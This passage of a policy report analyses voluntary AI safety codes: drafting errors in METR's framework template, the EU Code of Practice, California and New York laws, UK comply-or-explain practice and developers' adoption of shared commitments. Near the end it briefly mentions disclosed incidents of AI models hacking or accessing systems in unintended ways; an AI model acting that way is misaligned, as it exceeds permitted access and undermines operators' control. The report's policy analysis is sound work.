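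Measure 4.1 also requires the company to show that its safeguards are good enough, by justifying how its tiers keep each risk acceptable. METR explains why a model at the eight-hour level would be dangerous, but a note in the template says that the safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier". It adds that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers should feel free to choose others.

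### The risks of copying

New standard wording has had few users to catch its mistakes, and METR's template contains some. The EU Code forbids a company to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet five conditions. Four are prohibitions, for example on deliberately disrupting access to the model. The fifth is that evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. When METR adapted the passage, it moved the words "do not" to the start of the list, where they apply to all five conditions. Read literally, the template commits a company not to retaliate as long as evaluators do *not* follow the disclosure procedure. A court would probably see what METR meant, but any company that copies the sentence will repeat the error, which is in both the August and November versions.

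There are smaller slips too. The Code says other researchers should be able to repeat an evaluation with the same "computational techniques", but the template has "compression techniques". In November METR raised the security level for its AI research tier from SL3 to SL4 but kept the old description of the attackers that level should stop.

One sentence in the template begins "Safety mitigations we currently use include" and lists measures such as cleaning the training data. It describes an imaginary company, so a real company that left it in might be making a false statement. METR notes in its footnotes that SB 53 covers materially false or misleading statements by a developer about how it implements its framework.

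The template also turns some of the Code's suggestions into promises. Measure 3.5 gives bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, as one example of how a company might monitor a released model. The template says that the company's monitoring "will utilize" suitable methods and lists bug bounties among them. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that forgets to delete an item may end up with a duty that neither the Code nor the law would otherwise have imposed. Someone therefore has to check every line against what the company does, which offsets part of the time saved by using the template.

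### How much of the work is done?

The table brings together what a developer gets from the safety chapter and the template, and what it still has to supply.

| Subject | What the texts provide | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment procedure | The order of the steps and the rule against proceeding | Testing points and its own acceptance criteria |
| Reporting | Deadlines and required contents | The facts of each model or incident |
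| Roles | Four functions and an arrangement that satisfies the duty | The people or posts |
| Thresholds | METR's examples for three of the four named risks | Tiers it can defend, including one for manipulation |
| Mitigations | Detailed security measures and examples of other safeguards | A choice for each tier, with evidence that it works |
| Justifications | Headings and prompts | Almost all the reasoning |
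| Resources | Categories such as staff, money and computing power | The amounts |

The provisions on procedures, reporting and roles are nearly complete. They save a company work, because one that started from the AI Act alone would have to devise a whole process from a few general words. The chapter took nine months and several rounds of comments to write. METR then traced passages to their legal sources, and its November revision alone added 92 footnotes. A developer with a small legal team might get most of the pages of its framework from these provisions.

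But the hardest decisions are probably about thresholds and the reasons for them. Few people would argue for long about whether incident updates are due every four weeks, but a threshold determines when a company must pay for stronger security or delay a product, so its researchers and sales staff may well disagree about where to set it. The company also needs evidence about what its models can do and what an attacker could achieve with them.

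METR's revisions suggest that the numbers are hard to settle. In August, a model reached METR's tier for AI research if it could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. In November METR raised this to 40 hours, writing in its changelog only that it had defined these tiers more clearly. It left the cyber test at eight hours. METR may have had good reasons for both choices, but a developer would need its own reasons to copy either number.

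Developers still have to choose a threshold, but the template saves some of the work of writing one. Arguing that the example of eight hours is too high or too low is easier than starting from an empty page. The template also shows what a usable tier needs: a capability, a way to measure it, and safeguards that apply from a stated point.

There was a reasonable case for leaving the Code's thresholds open. The chapter's introduction acknowledges that the best methods for understanding and securing these models are still evolving, and a fixed number might soon be out of date. But the Code could have treated thresholds the way it treats roles, by naming a tier for cyberattacks that satisfies Measure 4.1 and letting companies propose a better one. METR's test might serve as a first draft, but METR has no authority to promise that a company using it complies.

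The missing thresholds matter even more to readers, who accounted for most of the hours saved in the invented example of the twelve developers. That example allowed three hours to read each company's variant of the form. If two companies both started from METR's template, a reader could skim the sections on roles and incident reports but would still have to find out whether the two companies' eight-hour challenges were equally hard, and three hours might not be enough for that.

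## How can law make a voluntary code the default?

METR's template and the EU Code commit only the developers that choose them. Lawmakers who want more developers to use a code can change what happens to those that do nothing, without making the code compulsory. They can let a company use the code to prove it has met another legal duty. They can also make each company publish its commitments and keep them, tell courts that an outside audit is relevant, or require a company to publicly explain where it departs from the code. None of these makes a code apply automatically, as a seller's warranty does, but a duty to explain comes closest.

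### Using a code to prove compliance

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have technical documentation and a copyright policy, among other things. Article 55 adds risk assessment and security requirements for the most advanced models. Under both articles, a provider may rely on a code of practice, as provided for in Article 56, to show that it complies. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the EU Code is adequate for this purpose.

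Signing the Code mostly changes what a company has to justify to the regulator. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden, and its answers to common questions give some idea of how this might work. For signatories, the Commission will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". A signatory can therefore organise its evidence around the Code's measures and doesn't have to persuade the regulator that they were the right ones to choose. A company that hasn't signed must report what it does and explain how this satisfies the Act. It may also get more requests for information, and for access to test its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

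The Commission suggests that non-signatories could do this through a "gap analysis", which compares their own measures with those in the Code. This gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. For example, a non-signatory that tests a new model using only its own staff would have to explain in its gap analysis why that is good enough, because the Code normally requires outside evaluators. Declining to sign could therefore raise a company's specification costs, since it would still have to read and interpret the Code and then write the comparison.

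However, the Code states in its list of objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could accept that a signatory followed every measure and still find that it broke the law. Thresholds are an obvious subject for such a dispute, because each signatory sets its own.

The Act gives more protection to companies that follow a harmonised standard than to those that sign the Code. A European standards body writes these technical standards at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following one has met the duties it covers, so a regulator that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption and still have to demonstrate their compliance, though they can use a text the regulator has already approved to do so. Providers can rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available.

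The Commission has made the Code easy to join and leave. It told early signatories that it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment, and would assume they were acting in good faith. A signatory can withdraw at any time. A cautious company therefore risks little by signing, but its customers can't count on it remaining a signatory. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company has signed, so a company that withdraws has to prove compliance by its own means.

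### Making companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks but doesn't provide a text to adopt. A standard code could still become part of a framework through one of the required topics. According to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could respond by copying the relevant parts of the EU Code into its framework, and California could then hold the developer to them. But because the law only requires the developer to describe its approach, a paragraph on how it reviews outside standards and why it follows few of them would probably also be enough.

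The full duties apply only to a developer that meets the $500 million revenue test and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California would have to prove about 600 violations to reach a similar sum.

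SB 53 creates an unusual default because a developer's last published framework stays in force until the developer replaces it. A developer that makes a material change, including one that weakens its commitments, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The same law gives developers a reason to promise less. Before SB 53, a company could publish an ambitious promise at little legal risk. Now its lawyers have to ask whether the state could enforce that promise, and they may well cut it if the law doesn't require it. A shared code could counteract this if developers felt awkward about promising less than the code, but SB 53 doesn't name a code to compare them with.

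New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A developer subject to several of these laws would benefit from a single text that satisfied them all, but no government has promised to accept METR's attempt to combine the Californian and European rules.

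### Giving weight to outside audits

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors who have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when they lose the status. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

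Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors, and SB 813 doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer can use an audit as evidence if it followed a standard identified under the law. Such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces.

Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could show the court that a designated auditor had examined its safeguards under a recognised standard. The hospital could reply that the audit missed the weakness the criminals used. If courts found such audits persuasive, insurers and lawyers might start telling developers to get one, and the standard behind the audit would become the default. That could take years, and it depends on how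 judges rule in a kind of case they have not yet seen.

The March 2025 version of the bill offered a much stronger incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that this version would have given a developer civil immunity for harm from an AI model that a designated private body had certified. Many developers would presumably have wanted that, but an injured person would have lost the right to sue even if the private standard was too weak to prevent the injury. The final law contains no immunity, and Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework.

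AB 1405 imposes duties on the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor must give the company a signed report stating that the audit followed AB 1405. The auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair the auditor's independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can avoid some of these requirements.

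Together, the two laws could increase demand for a safety code, though neither contains one. An auditor has to read a developer's commitments closely enough to decide whether the developer kept them. If ten clients each have their own framework, the auditor has to work out ten sets of tests. If they shared a common text, the auditor could reuse most of its procedures and compare the results. Auditors would be among the readers who gain most from standard wording, and they could pass the savings on through lower fees.

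### Comply or explain

Companies listed in the UK have worked for more than thirty years under a code that they can depart from if they give reasons. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, maintains this UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers matters such as the make-up of company boards. As the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) explains, the UK's Listing Rules require companies to apply the code's broad principles. Companies can either comply with its more detailed provisions or explain why they don't.

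Under Provision 19, for example, the chair of the board should not stay for more than nine years. A British company can keep its chair for twelve, but it has to disclose and defend its departure from the provision in its annual report. It starts with the full list of provisions and has to account for each one it drops. By contrast, a company can ignore the EU Code without mentioning particular measures unless the regulator asks about them, and a developer under SB 53 can leave out a safeguard that it never promised.

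Most companies report full compliance with the code, although they are free to depart from its provisions. The FRC's latest review covered 100 randomly selected companies, and Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that 39 of them departed from at least one provision. The figure was 25 in 2025 and 28 in 2024, and the longer-term average is around a third. Part of the rise could be chance, given the sample size, and this was also the first review under a new version of the code.

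Some of those reports were wrong. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from a provision without disclosing it. An AI code that worked this way would need someone to check the companies that declared no exceptions as well as those that declared many.

The explanations vary a lot. Almost all the companies that departed in the latest review identified the provision they had departed from, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026), but the FRC thought their explanations could be better. In 2023 it had also found many examples of generic language, as The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed* reported. In one explanation that the FRC reproduces, the company wrote only that the non-executive directors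 had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". An investor can't learn from this why a new chair would not do the job as well.

The FRC contrasts this with an explanation from Rolls-Royce. Under the code, the head of the committee that sets executive pay should already have served on it for a year. Rolls-Royce appointed Irene Dorner after five months because her predecessor had left the board. The company gave the dates, noted that Dorner had attended six of the committee's meetings, and described her earlier experience managing human resources at HSBC and how she and her predecessor had consulted shareholders together. These details let a reader assess the company's reasons for the appointment and disagree with them.

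The FRC also worries about companies that comply too readily. It thinks some investors and their advisers have turned a flexible code into a compliance exercise, so companies aim for a clean record and fill their reports with standard phrases. In the FRC's view, a good explanation for departing from the code can be evidence of better governance than rote compliance. This would be a danger for AI safety if the code contained a poor test, because a developer with a better one might run the code's test anyway to avoid having to explain itself.

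The British system also relies on shareholders, who read the explanations and can vote against directors. People who might suffer from an unsafe AI model have no such vote. A developer could publish a weak explanation for skipping outside evaluators and lose nothing unless a regulator, a large customer or its own investors objected. A comply-or-explain code would make departures easier for readers to find, but it would discourage them only if someone with influence over the company cared about them.

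### Who can enforce these laws?

Most of these arrangements are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

| Law or code | Who can act | What they can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the EU Code | The Commission, through its AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Power to fine model providers since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
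| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General | Seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency | Suspend or end an auditor's designation | Agency must set the rules by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | The same agency, with referral to the Attorney General | Remove an auditor from the register | Register due by January 2029 |
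| UK Corporate Governance Code | Shareholders and the FRC | Vote against directors; publish criticism | Annual FRC reviews |

Customers and members of the public cannot sue under SB 53, so enforcing a developer's promise depends on the Attorney General's willingness to act. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on a different law, so a judgment could show how a court treats a careless developer without settling what it means to "comply with" a framework.

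In the EU, signatories have another reason to keep to the Code, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that made an honest mistake might pay less than a company that never signed. But the Act doesn't specify the size of the reduction, so a company can't easily factor it in.

### What happens when a rule is only an option

There is some evidence on how much it matters whether a rule applies automatically or companies have to choose it. Listokin (2009), in *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do*, compared American companies under state takeover laws. He looked particularly at "fair price" rules, which protect shareholders from a bidder that pays well for control of a company and then offers less for the remaining shares. In Connecticut, for instance, a bid that doesn't offer a fair price for every share needs approval from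 the company's board and from the holders of 80% of all shares and two-thirds of the shares the bidder doesn't own.

The comparison was possible because states treated these rules differently. In some states, a fair price rule applied unless a company opted out. Georgia offered a ready-made rule that companies could opt into. Other states, including Delaware, had no fair price statute, but companies could write such a rule into their charters. Companies in any of these states could therefore choose whether to have the protection, and the main legal difference was the default.

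Georgia's version resembles a standard-form code that a company must adopt in full or not at all. The rule applies only if a company's bylaws "specifically provide that all of such requirements are applicable" (Justia, *§ 14-2-1113. Requirements inapplicable unless specifically in corporate bylaw*, 2019). Legal scholars call this kind of ready-made option a menu.

Listokin found that 40% of companies in Georgia had a fair price rule, compared with 28% in states with no fair price statute. *The Case Against Statutory Menus in Corporate Law* (Häusermann, 2012) reports these figures and notes that the method controlled for differences between the companies, including some that Listokin couldn't observe directly. A 2005 draft of the study showed a much larger gap, 57% to 20%, according to *Menus Matter* (Ayres, 2006). The published gap of 12 percentage points is the safer figure, but it is still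 based on one state and one kind of rule.

Default rules also made a large difference. In the draft, a company that went public in Georgia after the state passed its law was 37 percentage points less likely to have fair price protection than a similar company in an opt-out state. Most companies in both places had access to good lawyers who could have changed the default with a few lines of text, but many evidently kept it.

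However, Listokin found that companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured management than defaults that favoured investors. Takeover defences tend to protect managers' jobs, so managers had little reason to remove them. A safety code mostly burdens the developer, who would also decide whether to opt out. More companies would therefore probably opt out of an automatic safety rule than opted out of a fair price rule, unless doing so was embarrassing or expensive.

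Researchers disagree about why Georgia's option had an effect. Listokin thinks it saved companies the cost of drafting the rule and keeping it up to date. If he is right, a free private template should help AI developers in the same way. Häusermann doubts this, because private publishers had been selling standard corporate documents for about a century without the state's help. He thinks Georgia's law reassured companies that courts would uphold the rule against a hostile bidder. On that view, the EU Code's main attraction is the official finding that it is adequate, which METR could not match with better drafting.

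Ayres suggests that a legislature makes an option look acceptable, and harder to refuse, by naming it in a statute. He and Jennifer Brown had tried a private alternative, a free certification mark for employers that promised not to discriminate on the basis of sexual orientation. They took the promise almost word for word from a bill that Congress had failed to pass, and an employer could adopt it online with a few clicks. Many universities at first declined, and other employers argued that it would expose them to lawsuits. Ayres believed that far more employers would have joined if Congress had offered the same choice, but this was a guess.

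His experience suggests that companies may not adopt a code just because it is available. Drafting cost the employers nothing, and many of the companies he hoped to attract already supported the bill in public, yet they hesitated to give anyone an enforceable right. Even in Georgia, where the state had written an optional rule that managers had reason to like, 60% of companies did not have it. An AI safety code offered on the same terms would be more demanding, so a government that only offers one should expect many developers not to sign it.

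## Have AI developers adopted shared codes, and do they follow them?

AI developers have signed at least five shared safety texts since 2023, but signing is only the first level of adoption. Some texts also require each company to publish its own document, such as a safety framework. A company that signs may still fail to publish that document, leave the shared wording out of it, or not follow it.

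The third level matters most for specification costs, because readers save time only if companies use the same words. The fourth matters most for safety. Both are much harder to measure than the number of companies that have signed a code.

### Signing

The White House collected the first signatures in three rounds: seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). All sixteen accepted the same eight commitments, which fill three pages and include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier could have signed it without having to do anything. When the second group joined, the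 White House changed the coverage to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at or after the Seoul summit of 2024 included developers from China, South Korea, Europe and the Middle East. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to publish safety frameworks identifying the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. They agreed to define those thresholds with governments and others before a summit in France in early 2025.

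The EU Code had 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. In April, the European Commission had listed 28 full signatories. Eight little-known companies, including Lawise and Humane Technology, had since left the list, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined it. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or they may not have provided the kind of model the Code covers. All the large developers stayed, so the lower total doesn't mean that the Code lost support among frontier developers.

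Two more texts followed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally" binding. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon were also at the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign.

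On 9 November President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six governments, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not.

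The table shows which of the better-known developers had signed each text by mid-November 2026.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
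| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |

Meta signed three of the five shared texts, so it does not object to such texts in general. When it declined the EU Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Google had similar complaints but signed the Code.

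At least one other voluntary text was hard for companies to judge. In August 2026 the US government finished a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and invited some developers to a briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the document. Companies without an invitation might therefore have had to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not seen. Customers and researchers also cannot use an unpublished code to compare developers.

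### Publishing a framework

The Seoul commitments are the best test of whether signatories produce the document they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that by late 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

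METR had already counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so that total had not changed for months. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so most of those must have appeared in the first three months of the year, around the time of the French summit. The deadline seems to have prompted willing companies to publish, and the rest felt little pressure once it had passed.

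Some companies had still not published full safety frameworks by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers on 37 indicators using evidence up to 3 June, urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to do so. It made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not Seoul signatories. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The laws may therefore have done more to improve existing frameworks than to produce new ones.

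Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the whole EU Code, so it would have to send any such framework to the AI Office but wouldn't have to publish it in full. A count of public frameworks can therefore miss companies that have complied with the Code.

### Reusing the wording

The published frameworks resemble each other in outline. In December 2025 METR found that all twelve described safeguards for released models and eleven described security for model weights, but only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. The wording also varied in strength. Under Amazon's framework, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold, while xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

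The EU Code requires signatories to assess four risks, including large-scale manipulation, but at the end of 2025 most signatories' public frameworks did not show how they handled manipulation. Seven of the twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Code's safety chapter, and METR's comparison shows manipulation as a covered risk for only one of them, Google. (Nvidia covered it too but had not signed.) The other six may address manipulation in documents they send to the AI Office, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

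The Code also requires risk tiers to be measurable, but Microsoft, a signatory, wrote in its framework that it used "qualitative capability thresholds" because they were more flexible. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. All three have signed the Code. However, the AI Office has not published a ruling on what "measurable" means, and it might accept tiers that the institute's reviewers would reject.

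Shared wording may be more common in the documents that companies write for regulators. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI reportedly did something similar in May 2026. Separate documents could save lawyers time, because they can follow the statute's list of topics in one and leave the company's own policy alone. Readers may have more work, since they have to read two documents per company and figure out which promises the law can enforce.

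Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these compliance documents with SB 53 or with METR's template, and METR's index of company policies doesn't list any as an adaptation of its draft. A researcher could check for copying fairly easily, starting with the template's distinctive mistakes, such as "compression techniques". A company that repeated one probably took it from METR. But a careful company would correct the mistakes, so their absence would prove little, and the researcher would also have to compare longer passages.

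The evidence for reuse is weak so far. Companies share an idea of what a safety framework contains, which makes the documents easier to navigate, but they have not visibly adopted common definitions or thresholds, which take readers the most time to compare.

### Keeping the White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether companies kept shared promises covers the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats and gave only the relevant staff access to the weights. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it.

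The sixteen companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. The paper gives two averages, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores fit the lower one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each out of three, so Google and Amazon, the only others to score, had at most one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

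The highest average score was 92.2%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but it was inflated because many companies received full marks for not making models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Several of them followed an existing industry standard, which gave them a shared method for meeting the commitment.

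All these figures measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible. The scoring was generous in other ways, because Wang and colleagues gave points for minimal steps where a commitment was vaguely worded. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material.

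The study also shows how vague wording in a shared text makes compliance harder to assess. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and disagreed on 117 of them, almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of disagreement. They had to write their own criteria for phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", which the White House had left undefined. The three-page text saved companies drafting time by leaving much of the specification to whoever wanted to check compliance. But Wang and colleagues had to write the criteria only once, since the same ones applied to all sixteen companies.

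Companies' individual frameworks are no easier to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found that many commitments, though written for one company's circumstances, were so vague that it was hard to tell whether the company had kept them.

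The White House scores also don't show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed next averaged 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Every company scored a point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. Some companies in the second group largely didn't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

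There is much less public evidence on conduct under the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index allows a rough comparison. Its panel of seven experts graded each company's safety framework, giving an F to Mistral, which signed the Code, and a C- to Meta, which refused to. These grades don't measure compliance with the Code. The panel relied on public material and a company survey, which Mistral didn't return, and the AI Office may have seen documents that the panel had not. Still, a customer who chose between the two based on the list of signatories would have picked the company whose framework the experts graded lower.

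### The promise to pause

Companies can also change a promise before they have to keep it. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the summer of 2026 four of the eight companies whose frameworks had set conditions for halting development had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The four were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would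 set the pace. METR lists four further versions of the policy since then, up to 3.4.

The institute's reviewers described the industry's retreat as a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks in general. They urged Anthropic to restore its pause commitments, though they gave its framework a B-, the highest grade among the nine companies. Their criticism has force, because a promise to stop matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, which is when competitors are close behind. An exception for close competition could therefore cover most of the cases where the promise would have made a difference.

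But Anthropic's argument is serious, and it suggests another use for a shared code, one that has little to do with drafting costs. A company that fears losing ground by pausing alone might still accept a rule because its competitors had also agreed to be bound by it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A standard clause could supply those definitions, but agreeing on them would be much harder than writing them.

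All four companies that later weakened their own pledges had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a shared promise to stop. The Seoul text did not change when they rewrote their policies. Someone could argue that a company breaks the promise if it develops a model with inadequate safeguards because a competitor is ahead. The company could reply that it had defined its thresholds differently, as the text allowed. The Seoul commitments have no judge or regulator to settle this dispute, whereas under the EU Code the AI Office could take up a similar one.

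### Do vaguer texts get more signatures?

A text that requires little, or is vague about what it requires, should be easier to sign. The Accord and the EU Code are good texts to compare because the Accord is much less detailed. The table takes the Accord's wording from Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

| Subject | The Accord | The EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and hacking by the models themselves | Four named risks and any other systemic risks the company finds |
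| Thresholds | None | Measurable tiers, set by the company |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |
| Decision to proceed | No rule, but the company must fix any issues identified | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Serious incidents | No deadlines for reporting | First report within 2 to 15 days |
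| Board | An independent committee must oversee the controls | A committee is part of one arrangement that satisfies the Code |

The Accord is one page long, and Basu (2026) calls it deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor. A company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired a large firm to inspect its controls every month or paid a consultant for one short visit.

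Even its firmest sentence can be read in two ways. Companies agree to have robust internal controls, partly to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine links this commitment to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. If the companies are promising a result, a single break-in by a model breaches the commitment. If the quoted words only describe the purpose of the controls, a company's models could break into several systems and the company could still say that its controls had been robust.

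Though weaker than the Code on other points, the Accord is stricter on two. It requires an outsider to assess the company's controls, whereas the Code's outside evaluators mainly test models. It also requires an independent board committee, which the Code includes only as part of one acceptable arrangement. A vague text can therefore still require a lot of work from a company that takes it seriously.

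The Accord has six signatories and the much more detailed Code has 21, but this gap is weak evidence that vagueness doesn't help attract signatories. Company leaders signed the Accord at a single meeting, whereas any provider of general-purpose models has been able to sign the Code since July 2025. The Code's demanding safety chapter has no practical effect for most of its smaller signatories. Signing the Code also helps a company show that it complies with a law that binds it anyway, while the Accord offers no comparable legal benefit.

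It is fairer to compare how the same companies treated different texts. Of the six that signed the Accord, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed one chapter, and Meta and Nvidia had signed none of it. But Meta and Nvidia had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which were loosely worded, like the Accord. This fits the idea that some companies will accept a general promise but refuse a detailed one.

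The Paris call fits less well. Its developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices. They also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and observes that it contains no shared risk limits. BetaKit adds that it's not yet clear how anyone will enforce it. But the loose wording wasn't enough to get Google to sign, even though it had already accepted the stricter Code. Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI didn't sign either.

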